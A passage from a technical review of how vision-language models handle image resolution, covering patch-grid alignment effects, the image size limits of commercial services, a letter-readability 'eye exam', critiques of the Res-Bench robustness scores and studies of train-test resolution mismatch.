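For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, padding and cropping changed answers barely more often than shifts did, even though shifts cannot cross thresholds. Thresholds are evidently only one source of instability. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted every changed answer, even if correctness was unaffected.

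Many unstable answers may be close to guesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of NaturalBench questions correctly, and 88% of those whose answers stayed the same under every image change. These stable questions made up 71% of the total, so accuracy on the rest must have been about 56%, little better than chance for questions with two options. The type of question also matters. On SeedBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, shifts changed the answer at least once for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene.

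Average accuracy can hide these changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), shifting the image changed at least one of the newer Qwen3-VL-2B's answers for 16.8% of SeedBench images. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

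### Patterns that line up with the patch grid

A shift changes which details fall inside the same patch, and Schild and de Melo name this as one source of unstable answers. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect in *Steal the Patch Size* by asking models for the dimensions of a grid of coloured squares, usually 6 by 6. They varied the width D of the squares in pixels. Accuracy fell at regular intervals, when the width of a square inside the model was a whole multiple of the patch size P:

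D = kP, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

At these widths, every border between squares falls on a border between patches, so each patch contains a single colour. At other widths, many patches straddle two squares and contain an edge that the encoder can detect directly.

Qwen3-VL-30B, which has 16-pixel patches, did worst at widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse at multiples of 16, and Claude 3.7 and 4.5 did worse at multiples of 14. GPT-4o showed no regular pattern until Hu and colleagues padded the images to a fixed canvas size, which suggests that GPT-4o resized every image to one size. The images were sharp, and neighbouring patches still differed in colour, so the information needed to count the squares had reached the encoder.

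Alignment has the opposite effect when the task is to read colours. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recover the colour of every cell in a grid from the output of the encoders in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Cells within one patch were easier to recover than cells split by a patch border. The encoders' output also contained far more detail than the models' answers. With three colours, the networks recovered every cell of a 32 by 32 grid, while the complete Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35% on a 12 by 12 grid, where guessing gives 33%. The networks were trained for this exact task and the models were not, so the gap overstates what a better prompt could recover.

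*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. It runs the encoder on several shifted patch grids, realigns the outputs and combines them, so the computation grows with the number of shifts. The method is for models that predict a value at each point of an image. A multimodal model produces text, so it would need another way to combine the results, such as a vote among its answers.

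## Size limits in commercial services and the smallest readable text

Users of a commercial service cannot change its encoder or patch grid, but most providers publish the size limits they apply to each image. These limits largely determine the smallest detail that can reach the model.

### What each service does to a large image

Claude models limit both the long side of an image and the number of tokens it uses, with each token covering 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* lists the limits as 2576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later, and 1568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for earlier models. The software shrinks an image that exceeds either limit to the largest size that meets both. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit is usually the stricter one. For example, an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels meets the earlier models'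 limit for the long side but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the software reduces it to 924 by 1307 pixels.

Gemini 3 and 4 models have four resolution settings, which allow at most 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image. The default is 1,120, the same as the high setting, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. The guide does not give the number of pixels per token, so Vohra and Xu estimated the image sizes from what the models could read.

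OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps images at full size by default, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the high setting, the service shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. OpenAI's guide does not cover GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, but Vohra and Xu tested both models and measured the same behaviour.

Qwen3.8-27B is an open model, so its limit depends on the host. The host in the tests followed the model's released software, which allows 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, or 16.8 million pixels. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* gives a similar limit of 16 million pixels for most of the Qwen models the company hosts.

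The table applies these rules to the 8000 by 6000 drone photo from the earlier sections, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. The Gemini sizes are estimates.

| Service and setting | Limit | Photo as the model receives it | Width of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 pixels, 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 5.5 pixels |
| Earlier Claude models | 1568 pixels, 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 3.2 pixels |
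| Gemini, low | 280 tokens | about 1,300 pixels wide | about 3 pixels |
| Gemini, medium | 560 tokens | about 1,700 pixels wide | about 4 pixels |
| Gemini, high or default | 1,120 tokens | 2,300 to 2,600 pixels wide | about 6 pixels |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | 3,100 to 3,400 pixels wide | about 8 pixels |
| OpenAI, default | 30,000 patches | rejected | – |
| OpenAI, high | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 4.6 pixels |
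| Qwen3.8-27B, hosted | 16,384 tokens | 4704 × 3520 | 11.8 pixels |

Newer Claude models scale the photo down to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which takes 79 columns and 60 rows of tokens, or 4,740 in total. One more pixel of width would start an 80th column and bring the total to 4,800, over the limit. The scale factor is therefore 2212/8000 = 0.277, and the car shrinks from 20 pixels to about 5.5.

The services also differ in whether they tell the user that an image is too large. By default, Claude's software shrinks such images without notice, although developers can choose to receive an error instead. It rejects any image with a side over 8000 pixels, which is exactly the width of the drone photo. OpenAI's service returns an error for this photo by default, because the photo needs 250 × 188 = 47,000 patches.

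These rules change between model versions. Under OpenAI's default settings, the car would be 2.6 pixels wide for GPT-4o, 4.6 for GPT-5.4 and about 9 for GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-6 Astra would not receive the photo. Setting names can also mislead. For GPT-5.4, the low setting allows 6,144 patches and the high setting only 2,500. Running the same large test images on a new model may therefore change the preprocessing as well as the network.

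### The eye exam

The limits show how large a detail is when it reaches the model, but not how large it must be for the model to read it. Vohra and Xu measured this minimum size for seven models in November 2026 with an "eye exam", the test with random five-character codes described in the first section. Each code was printed on a small white label and drawn from a set of 22 letters and digits that excluded look-alikes such as O and 0, so a blind guess would be right about once in five million tries. A thick red ring around the label made the code easy to find even in a much smaller copy of the image.

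The capitals had ten heights, from 4 to 128 pixels. The plain grey canvas around the label had four sizes: 1024 by 768, 2048 by 1536, 4096 by 3072 and 8000 by 6000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination of letter height and canvas size, a full test of one model setting took 800 images. A larger canvas made most services shrink the image more, although the letters in the file did not change.

For each canvas, they fitted a curve to the share of codes the model read exactly:

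p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln h))

where h is the height of the capitals and a and b are fitted numbers. The readable size is the height at which the curve reaches one half, h = e^(−a/b). The table gives it in pixels of the original image.

| Model and setting | 1024 canvas | 2048 canvas | 4096 canvas | 8000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, earlier limits | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
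| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, earlier limits | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
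| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, every model read half the codes at 6 pixels or less. On the largest, Sonnet needed 12.0 pixels to read half, up from 4.2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting needed 13.2, also up from 4.2.

Comparisons within one model are the most informative because the network stays the same. On the 4096 canvas, GPT-6.1 Sol needed text of 8.5 pixels at the high setting, which shrinks the image, but only 4 to 6 pixels at the default setting, which does not. Shrinking does not explain every error, because OpenAI's models also misread some large text at the default setting. For this reason, the table gives a range there instead of a fitted value.

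Vohra and Xu used these fits to predict the smallest readable letter size in an 8K photo (7680 by 4320 pixels). At default settings, they expect about 10 pixels for Qwen, 11 for Sonnet, and 13 for Haiku and the two Gemini models. OpenAI's default setting rejects a photo this large, which needs 32,400 patches, and its high setting would require letters of 14 to 16 pixels. These figures are for clean print at a marked place, and text in real photos is probably harder to read. In the same paper, they tested the models on 601 questions about real photos.

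### Recounting letters in received tokens

If shrinking were the only reason that larger canvases need larger letters, the readable size would be the same on every canvas once measured in the image the model receives. To test this, Vohra and Xu recounted the height of the letters in received tokens. A setting passed if it met two conditions:

- Token height had to predict the reads better than original pixel height, by at least 10 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.
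- The largest readable size in tokens, across the canvases, could be at most 25% above the smallest.

Token height predicted the reads better, by 39 to 358 points, wherever a service shrank images. Fewer settings met the second condition. Multiplying each readable size by the scale factor shows why, and the table gives the results in received pixels. The ratios are the same in tokens because a token covers a fixed number of pixels in these models.

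| Model and setting | 1024 canvas | 2048 canvas | 4096 canvas | 8000 canvas | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 1.7 |

Haiku passed at both its current and earlier limits, and so did Luna at the high setting. Sonnet came close. If shrinking were the only factor, Sonnet would need letters of about 15 pixels on the largest canvas, but it needed only 12. Letters drawn at 12 pixels and then shrunk may keep more of their shape, as shades of grey, than letters drawn at 4 pixels.

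The 25% line is somewhat arbitrary, and some results near it depend on how the curves are fitted. Many models went from reading few codes to reading nearly all of them between one letter height and the next, so the exact halfway point is uncertain. When Vohra and Xu varied a technical setting of the fit, Luna always passed, as did Haiku at its earlier limits. Sonnet always failed, and Haiku at its current limits sometimes failed.

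Comparing Claude's two sets of limits gives a more direct check. On the two largest canvases, the current limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the earlier ones, so the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times as large under the earlier limits. The measured ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8000 canvas, but about 1.55 for both on the 4096 canvas. The resize therefore explains much of what Claude can read, but probably not all of it.

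Gemini failed the test because the number of pixels each token covers varies with image size. At the high setting, a 4:3 image becomes 38 by 28 tokens whatever its size, so a token spans about 27 pixels of the 1024-pixel canvas and 211 pixels of the 8000-pixel canvas. If each token could hold only a fixed amount of detail, the smallest readable text would grow by the same factor, from 4.2 to about 33 pixels. It grew to only 13.2 pixels, so tokens must carry more detail when the image is larger.

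Vohra and Xu propose that Gemini 3.8 Flash shrinks large images to a long side fixed by the setting and leaves smaller images unchanged. The smallest readable text was 13.2 pixels on the largest canvas and 4.2 pixels in an unshrunk image. That ratio of 3.1 suggests that the model shrank the canvas's long side from 8,000 pixels to about 2,500. The estimate assumes that the model can't read letters smaller than 4.2 pixels, which is close to the smallest size tested. If it can, the true long side is shorter. The explanation fits Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite less well on the two smaller canvases.

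Qwen's smallest readable text grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller canvases, even though the host left them at full size. Vohra and Xu conclude that shrinking alone cannot explain this, but do not identify the cause. The letters reached the encoder unchanged, while the number of tokens rose from 768 to 12,288, nearly all of them covering blank grey canvas. Schild and de Melo found that related Qwen3-VL models got some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly when the same picture was enlarged to take up more tokens, and something similar may have happened here. If so, the weakness is in the network, and raising the pixel limit would not fix it and might make it worse.

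### Small targets on a small canvas

The eye exam measures how well models read codes. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Visible Pixel*, tested a wider range of small targets with a benchmark called FineSightBench. It places letters, shapes and small pictures of objects, each 4 to 48 pixels in size, on a canvas of 448 by 448 pixels. None of the services above would shrink a canvas of this size, which needs only 16 × 16 = 256 tokens on a Claude model. In some tasks the model must recognise the targets, and in others it must count them, put them in order or describe their positions.

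Recognition improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then levelled off. This is compatible with the 4 to 6 pixels of the eye exam, which is the size at which half the answers are right, because accuracy can keep improving above that size. The targets also differ, and a small picture of a rabbit may need more pixels than a printed letter.

Counting, ordering and spatial tasks remained difficult even with larger targets. Li and colleagues conclude that models can recognise small things before they can reason about them reliably. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when the relevant detail survives preprocessing and is large enough to recognise.

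Patch size does not seem to set the limit on recognition. A 12-pixel target can fit inside one 16-pixel patch, and a code with letters 4 pixels tall can fit inside one of Claude's 28-pixel tokens. Li and colleagues point out that the encoder receives all the pixels within a patch, so in principle it can detect details much smaller than the patch.

### Why page resolution made no difference in ReadBench

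An earlier experiment seems to contradict the eye exam. For *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) converted text from existing benchmarks into images of A4 pages and asked models questions about it. Before choosing a resolution, they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on pages at 72 to 300 pixels per inch, found little variation in its scores, and concluded that lower resolution does not harm reading. *TIL* (Clavié and Brand, 2025), a blog post about the benchmark, gives the page sizes as 595 by 841 pixels at the lowest resolution and 2481 by 3507 at the highest.

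The height of the letters resolves most of the conflict. The pages used 12-point Arial. A point is 1/72 of an inch, and Arial capitals are about 0.72 times as tall as the nominal type size. At r pixels per inch, capitals in s-point type therefore have a height of

h = 0.72 × s × r/72

pixels. The table compares the 12-point type in the experiment with two smaller sizes that it did not include. The middle column is the resolution that Clavié and Brand chose for the full benchmark.

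| Type size | 72 pixels per inch | 92.9 pixels per inch | 300 pixels per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 8.6 pixels | 11 pixels | 36 pixels |
| 8 points | 5.8 pixels | 7.4 pixels | 24 pixels |
| 6 points | 4.3 pixels | 5.6 pixels | 18 pixels |

Even at the lowest resolution tested, capitals were nearly 9 pixels tall, about twice the height most models in the eye exam needed on a small canvas. The letters were still readable, so the experiment could not show at what resolution reading fails. Footnotes in 6-point type would have been a harder test because their capitals are close to the minimum readable height at 72 pixels per inch.

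Shrinking by the service would not change this conclusion much. Capitals in 12-point type take up about 1% of an A4 page's height at any resolution, so they stay at least 5 pixels tall if the page is at least about 490 pixels tall when it reaches the model. Google likewise advises that PDF quality usually stops improving at the medium setting and that the high setting rarely helps with standard documents. The medium setting has an estimated long side of 1,700 pixels, which would make 12-point capitals about 17 pixels tall.

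A misread letter also matters more in the eye exam, because a model can often guess a blurred word from the rest of the sentence but cannot guess a missing character in a random code. ReadBench's resolution test also covered only one model, which is older than those in the eye exam and may need larger letters. The test supports only the claim that 72 pixels per inch was enough for Gemini 2.0 Flash with ordinary print on a single page, which is narrower than the paper's claim.

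The capitals on the street sign are 30 pixels tall in a 4000 by 3000 photo. That is 1% of the image's height, the same proportion as 12-point print on an A4 page, and newer Claude models should read them easily. In an 8000 by 6000 photo, 30-pixel letters would be downsampled to about 8 pixels, which is still above the readable size, but 10-pixel letters would shrink to less than 3.

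## Accuracy from 112 to 1,344 pixels in fixed, tiled and native designs

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than the eye exam, which measured when printed letters become readable. It measured how accuracy on many kinds of question changes as the whole image shrinks. After comparing eight models from 2024 and 2025, the paper concluded that native-resolution models are more accurate than tiling models but less robust to changes in resolution. The conclusion about robustness depends largely on how the paper scored it.

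### Twelve sizes of the same image

Li and colleagues drew their questions from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only images with both sides longer than 1,344 pixels. They also discarded questions that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5-72B could both answer without the image. This filtering reduced 69,840 candidates to 2,868, from which reviewers chose 1,200, or 200 for each of six abilities:

- coarse perception: the style or scene of a whole picture
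- fine-grained perception: the attributes, position or number of objects
- instance reasoning: comparisons and spatial relations between objects
- logical reasoning: charts, diagrams and science
- mathematics
- text reading.

Each image was resized to 12 versions, with the long side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112. For a 4:3 image, the smallest version is 112 by 84 pixels and the largest is 1,344 by 1,008, which has 144 times as many pixels.

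If A_i is a model's accuracy at the i-th of n = 12 sizes, the benchmark reports four scores:

- Average accuracy = (1/n) Σ A_i
- Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)), where d_i is the difference between a size's rank and the rank of its accuracy
- Absolute continuous error, ACE = Σ |A_{i+1} − A_i|, summed over the 11 steps between neighbouring sizes
- Relative continuous error, RCE = ACE / average accuracy.

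For example, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracies rank in the same order as the image sizes up to 784 pixels and slightly out of order above that. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/1716 = 0.951. The correlation shows whether accuracy tends to rise with size, but not by how much.

| Model | Design | 112 | 224 | 448 | 896 | 1,344 | Average | ρ | ACE | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
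| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 0.362 | 0.445 | 0.532 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.547 | 0.951 | 0.299 | 0.547 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 0.369 | 0.415 | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.573 | 0.519 | 0.951 | 0.226 | 0.437 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 0.420 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.519 | 0.944 | 0.159 | 0.306 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.527 | 0.909 | 0.170 | 0.323 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiled | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.519 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.428 |
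| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.380 | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.385 | 0.916 | 0.109 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.526 | 0.972 | 0.157 | 0.299 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.420 | 0.482 | 0.571 | 0.596 | 0.595 | 0.561 | 0.895 | 0.201 | 0.358 |

The paper prints MiniCPM-o's average as 0.510, but its 12 accuracies average 0.519, which also fits its RCE.

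### A stability score that penalises the use of detail

ACE adds up every change in accuracy, whether up or down. If U is the sum of all the rises and F the sum of all the falls, then ACE = U + F. The net gain from the smallest size to the largest is G = U − F, so

ACE = G + 2F.

MiniCPM-o's accuracy never falls, so its ACE is its total gain, 0.585 − 0.363 = 0.222. A model that ignored the image would have an ACE of zero. The table splits each open model's score into its two parts, whose sum may differ from the published ACE by 0.001 because of rounding.

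| Model | Design | Net gain, G | Sum of falls, F | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.226 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiled | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Most of each model's ACE comes from the accuracy it gained with larger images. mPLUG-Owl3 has the lowest, and therefore best, ACE, but it is the least accurate model at every size. Li and colleagues recognise that its low ACE is probably an artefact of its narrow range of accuracy, but they do not apply this reasoning to their comparison of tiled and native models. AUSC, the score Schild and de Melo used in their enlargement tests, would have a similar bias here, because a model that never reads small details has no correct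 answers about them to lose.

Only the falls show accuracy getting worse as the image gets larger, and they don't distinguish the fixed, tiled and native designs. Kimi-VL has smaller falls than LLaVA-OneVision, although it is much less stable by ACE. Many of the falls may be noise. If 8% of answers switched between right and wrong at random from one size to the next, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.008, or ten questions. Qwen2.5-VL's fall of 0.021 between 1,008 and 1,120 pixels is harder to dismiss as noise, but it is one of 88 steps in the table.

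Comparing accuracy at each image size is more useful for choosing a model. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy is 0.058 lower than LLaVA-OneVision's at 112 pixels and 0.044 lower at 224. It almost equals LLaVA-OneVision's at 336 and is higher from 448 onwards. Qwen2.5-VL also beats all three tiled models at every size from 560 pixels up. On these results, robustness is a reason to avoid Qwen2.5-VL only if the images are very small.

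Even the weakness on small images is not consistently tied to design. MiniCPM-o cuts images into tiles, yet it starts at the same accuracy as Qwen2.5-VL and has nearly the same ACE as Kimi-VL. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of design because it covers only two native models and three tiled ones, which also differ in training data and language models.

### Which questions need resolution

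Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each ability. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, the line rises by 0.02 for coarse perception and by 0.46 for text reading. The other four abilities have weak upward slopes, but these are averages over tasks that differ widely. The table gives accuracy at 112, 448 and 1,344 pixels.

| Task | GPT-4o | Kimi-VL | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
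| Understanding the scene | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.86 |
| Locating an object | 0.50 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.57 / 0.55 |
| Counting objects | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.54 / 0.61 |
| Naming an object's attribute | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.39 / 0.71 |
| Geometry | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.32 / 0.37 |
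| Questions about documents | 0.21 / 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.06 / 0.61 / 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.53 / 0.88 |
| Extracting key information | 0.02 / 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.01 / 0.38 / 0.65 |

Resolution strongly affects accuracy on questions about an object's attributes but hardly affects accuracy on questions about its position, although both count as fine-grained perception. This is possibly because a blurred shape is enough to show where an object is but not what is printed on it. Some tasks have so few questions that a single accuracy figure can mislead. Statistical analysis has only 24, so one answer changes accuracy by more than four percentage points.

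Text reading makes up a sixth of the benchmark but accounts for 46% of MiniCPM-o's total gain, 55% of Kimi-VL's and 63% of GPT-4o's. ACE therefore largely measures how well a model reads text once the image is large enough. LLaVA-OneVision's low ACE is partly due to poor reading. At 1,344 pixels, it extracted key information correctly 36% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Native models on the smallest images

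Unreadable text explains little of the 0.058 gap between Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision at 112 pixels. Both models fail almost completely on documents at that size, and text questions account for only about a ninth of the gap. The rest comes from other questions, which LLaVA-OneVision answers better from the same image.

Preprocessing could be responsible, because a tiling model enlarges a 112-pixel square to fill at least one tile, whereas a native model may encode it as it is. The number of tokens Qwen2.5-VL receives depends on the minimum image size in its settings. The default minimum is 4 tokens, but Li and colleagues ran their tests with a modified version of VLMEvalKit, an open-source testing toolkit. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit sets a minimum of 1,280 × 28 × 28 pixels (about a million) for Qwen models, while Qwen's official demo uses a minimum of 256 tokens.

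| Model and setting | A 112-pixel square becomes | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, model default | 112 × 112 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, official demo | 448 × 448 | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VLMEvalKit | 1008 × 1008 | 1,296 |
| InternVL's tiling rule | 448 × 448 | 256 |

If the toolkit's minimum applied, every square image from 112 to 1,008 pixels would reach Qwen2.5-VL at the same size and with 1,296 tokens. A shortage of tokens could therefore explain the model's low accuracy on small images only if Li and colleagues lowered or removed that minimum, and they do not report the pixel limits they used.

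Li and colleagues also padded images of 224 and 448 pixels with blank pixels to larger sizes. The model tested was evidently Qwen2.5-VL, since the scores without padding match that model's. Padding changed accuracy by between −0.011 and +0.008 for the 224-pixel images, and by between −0.007 and +0.021 for the 448-pixel images. Li and colleagues conclude that moderate padding helps and too much hurts, but most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Padding also lengthens the token sequence without giving the picture any more tokens, so these experiments cannot test whether the picture had too few.

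Super-resolution, in which a separate network enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, helped more:

| Original size | Size after super-resolution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy on real images of the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 448 | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 224 | 896 | 0.445 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| 448 | 896 | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.598 |

It recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the accuracy lost by shrinking the images. Some of this gain may come from the sharper edges and some from the extra tokens. Enlarging the same images with an ordinary bicubic filter would have separated the two effects, because that adds tokens but no detail.

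Liu and colleagues got better results on small images by using smaller patches, which work much like enlargement. This gives some indirect support to the token explanation. So at least part of a native model's weakness on small images is probably avoidable, though how much of it Res-Bench captured is unknown.

### Mismatch between training and test sizes

The idea that a network can fail on an image merely because of its size is older than multimodal models. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 224-pixel inputs and tested it at other sizes:

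| Test size (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, above the training size of 224, and then declined even though the larger inputs contained no less detail. Touvron and colleagues traced the peak to preprocessing. During training, the software cut a random region from each photo and enlarged it, while at test time it used most of the photo. Objects therefore appeared on average 0.80 times as large in testing as in training. Offsetting this difference requires test images of 280 pixels (224 / 0.80), close to the observed peak.

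Changing the input size also changed the network's activations. At 64 pixels, the share of zeros among the values that reach the final classifier rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, a pattern that did not occur in the classifier's training. To correct this, Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers at the test size, after which these values closely resembled those from the original training.

In *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a much larger mismatch effect in multimodal models. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on biomedical images at native resolution, a lower resolution or an even mix of the two, then tested each version at both resolutions. The table shows accuracy in percent on four tasks: identifying cell lines, identifying the effects of chemical compounds on cells, classifying cervical lesions and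 answering questions about pathology slides. The slides were too large for the hardware, so their "native" versions are reduced to about 3000 by 4000 pixels.

| Training images | Test images | Cell lines | Compounds | Cervical lesions | Pathology slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 97.20 | 79.10 | 98.45 | 61.49 |
| Low | Native | 64.35 | 29.00 | 82.90 | 58.91 |
| Mixed | Native | 95.20 | 78.00 | 97.93 | 61.34 |
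| Low | Low | 91.80 | 72.30 | 96.37 | 60.95 |
| Native | Low | 48.50 | 46.30 | 80.83 | 54.45 |
| Mixed | Low | 78.55 | 58.80 | 89.24 | 56.93 |

The model trained on small images did worse on sharper test images. Its accuracy on cell lines fell from 91.80% to 64.35%, and a loss of detail cannot explain the drop.

These figures also show roughly how much of the accuracy loss from shrinking came from missing information and how much came from the mismatch between training and test resolution. On cell lines, the model trained at native resolution lost 48.7 points when tested on small images. A model trained on small images scored only 5.4 points below the native result, so the small images still contained most of the necessary information. The other 43.3 points, or 89% of the loss, came from the mismatch. On the other three tasks, the mismatch accounts for 79 to 92% of the loss.

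General-purpose models probably suffer less from mismatch, because their training covers many image sizes, whereas the models in this study learned narrow tasks almost from scratch. Qwen2-VL-2B identified fewer than 4% of the cell lines before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report that native resolution improved the results of Qwen2-VL-7B, without fine-tuning, by an average of 4.0% on three sets of medical questions. Their results table shows smaller effects, with gains of 0.7 and 1.5 points on two sets and a loss of 0.5 points on the third.

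Tiling did not prevent accuracy from falling when training and test resolutions differed. InternVL2.5-2B, trained on native images of cervical lesions, fell from 99.12% to 83.47% when the test images were small, although a version trained on small images scored 97.25%. The original images have an aspect ratio of exactly 4:3, so InternVL's usual rule would cut them into 12 tiles at either size. If the experiment followed that rule and the small versions kept their proportions, the number of tokens did not change, and the drop must come from blur in the enlarged tiles.

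Enlarging small images to native size before testing brought accuracy close to the native result, reaching 93.1% on cell lines and 75.2% on compounds with the Lanczos filter. Bicubic enlargement beat bilinear by 2.5 and 3.3 points on these tasks, so the choice of filter can matter. The paper does not state which trained model was tested. If it was the one trained at native resolution, enlargement alone recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the resolution mismatch. Chen and colleagues recommend Lanczos for shrinking images, but they tested it only for enlarging them.

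### Training on mixed sizes

Mixed training almost eliminated the accuracy lost to the mismatch on native images, where the model scored 0.2 to 2.0 points below the one trained only on native images. It recovered only part of the loss on small images. Accuracy on cell lines rose from 48.50% to 78.55%, still 13 points below the model trained only on small images. One possible reason is that half of the training samples were small, so the model had fewer examples at each resolution.

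Li and colleagues tried a similar remedy on a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They resized each of 628 spatial-reasoning images to all 12 sizes and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 7,536 examples. None of the images appeared in the test set.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all tasks | 0.486 | 0.508 |
| ACE, all tasks | 0.224 | 0.220 |
| RCE, all tasks | 0.461 | 0.433 |
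| Average accuracy, instance reasoning | 0.454 | 0.607 |
| RCE, instance reasoning | 0.539 | 0.478 |

They describe this as a general improvement in robustness, but ACE barely changed. RCE, which is ACE divided by accuracy, fell mainly because the model became more accurate. On instance reasoning, multiplying RCE by accuracy gives an ACE of about 0.245 before training and 0.290 after it, so the absolute changes between sizes grew. RCE itself rose for coarse perception and text reading.

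The gain in spatial reasoning is large, but training on that kind of question could explain it. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same 628 images at a single size, which would have shown whether mixing sizes contributed to the gain.

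## Blur, noise and compression before and after resizing

Corruption benchmarks usually degrade an image before the model's own software resizes it, so the resizing also changes the corruption. The same blur can reach one model at full strength and another at a quarter of that strength, depending only on how much each model's software shrinks the image.

### How shrinking changes a corruption

A blur with a standard deviation of s pixels covers only s/k pixels after an image shrinks by a factor of k. By the measurements of Arslan and colleagues, the shrinking also adds a blur of its own, about half a received pixel. Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total in received pixels is about

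√((s/k)² + 0.5²).

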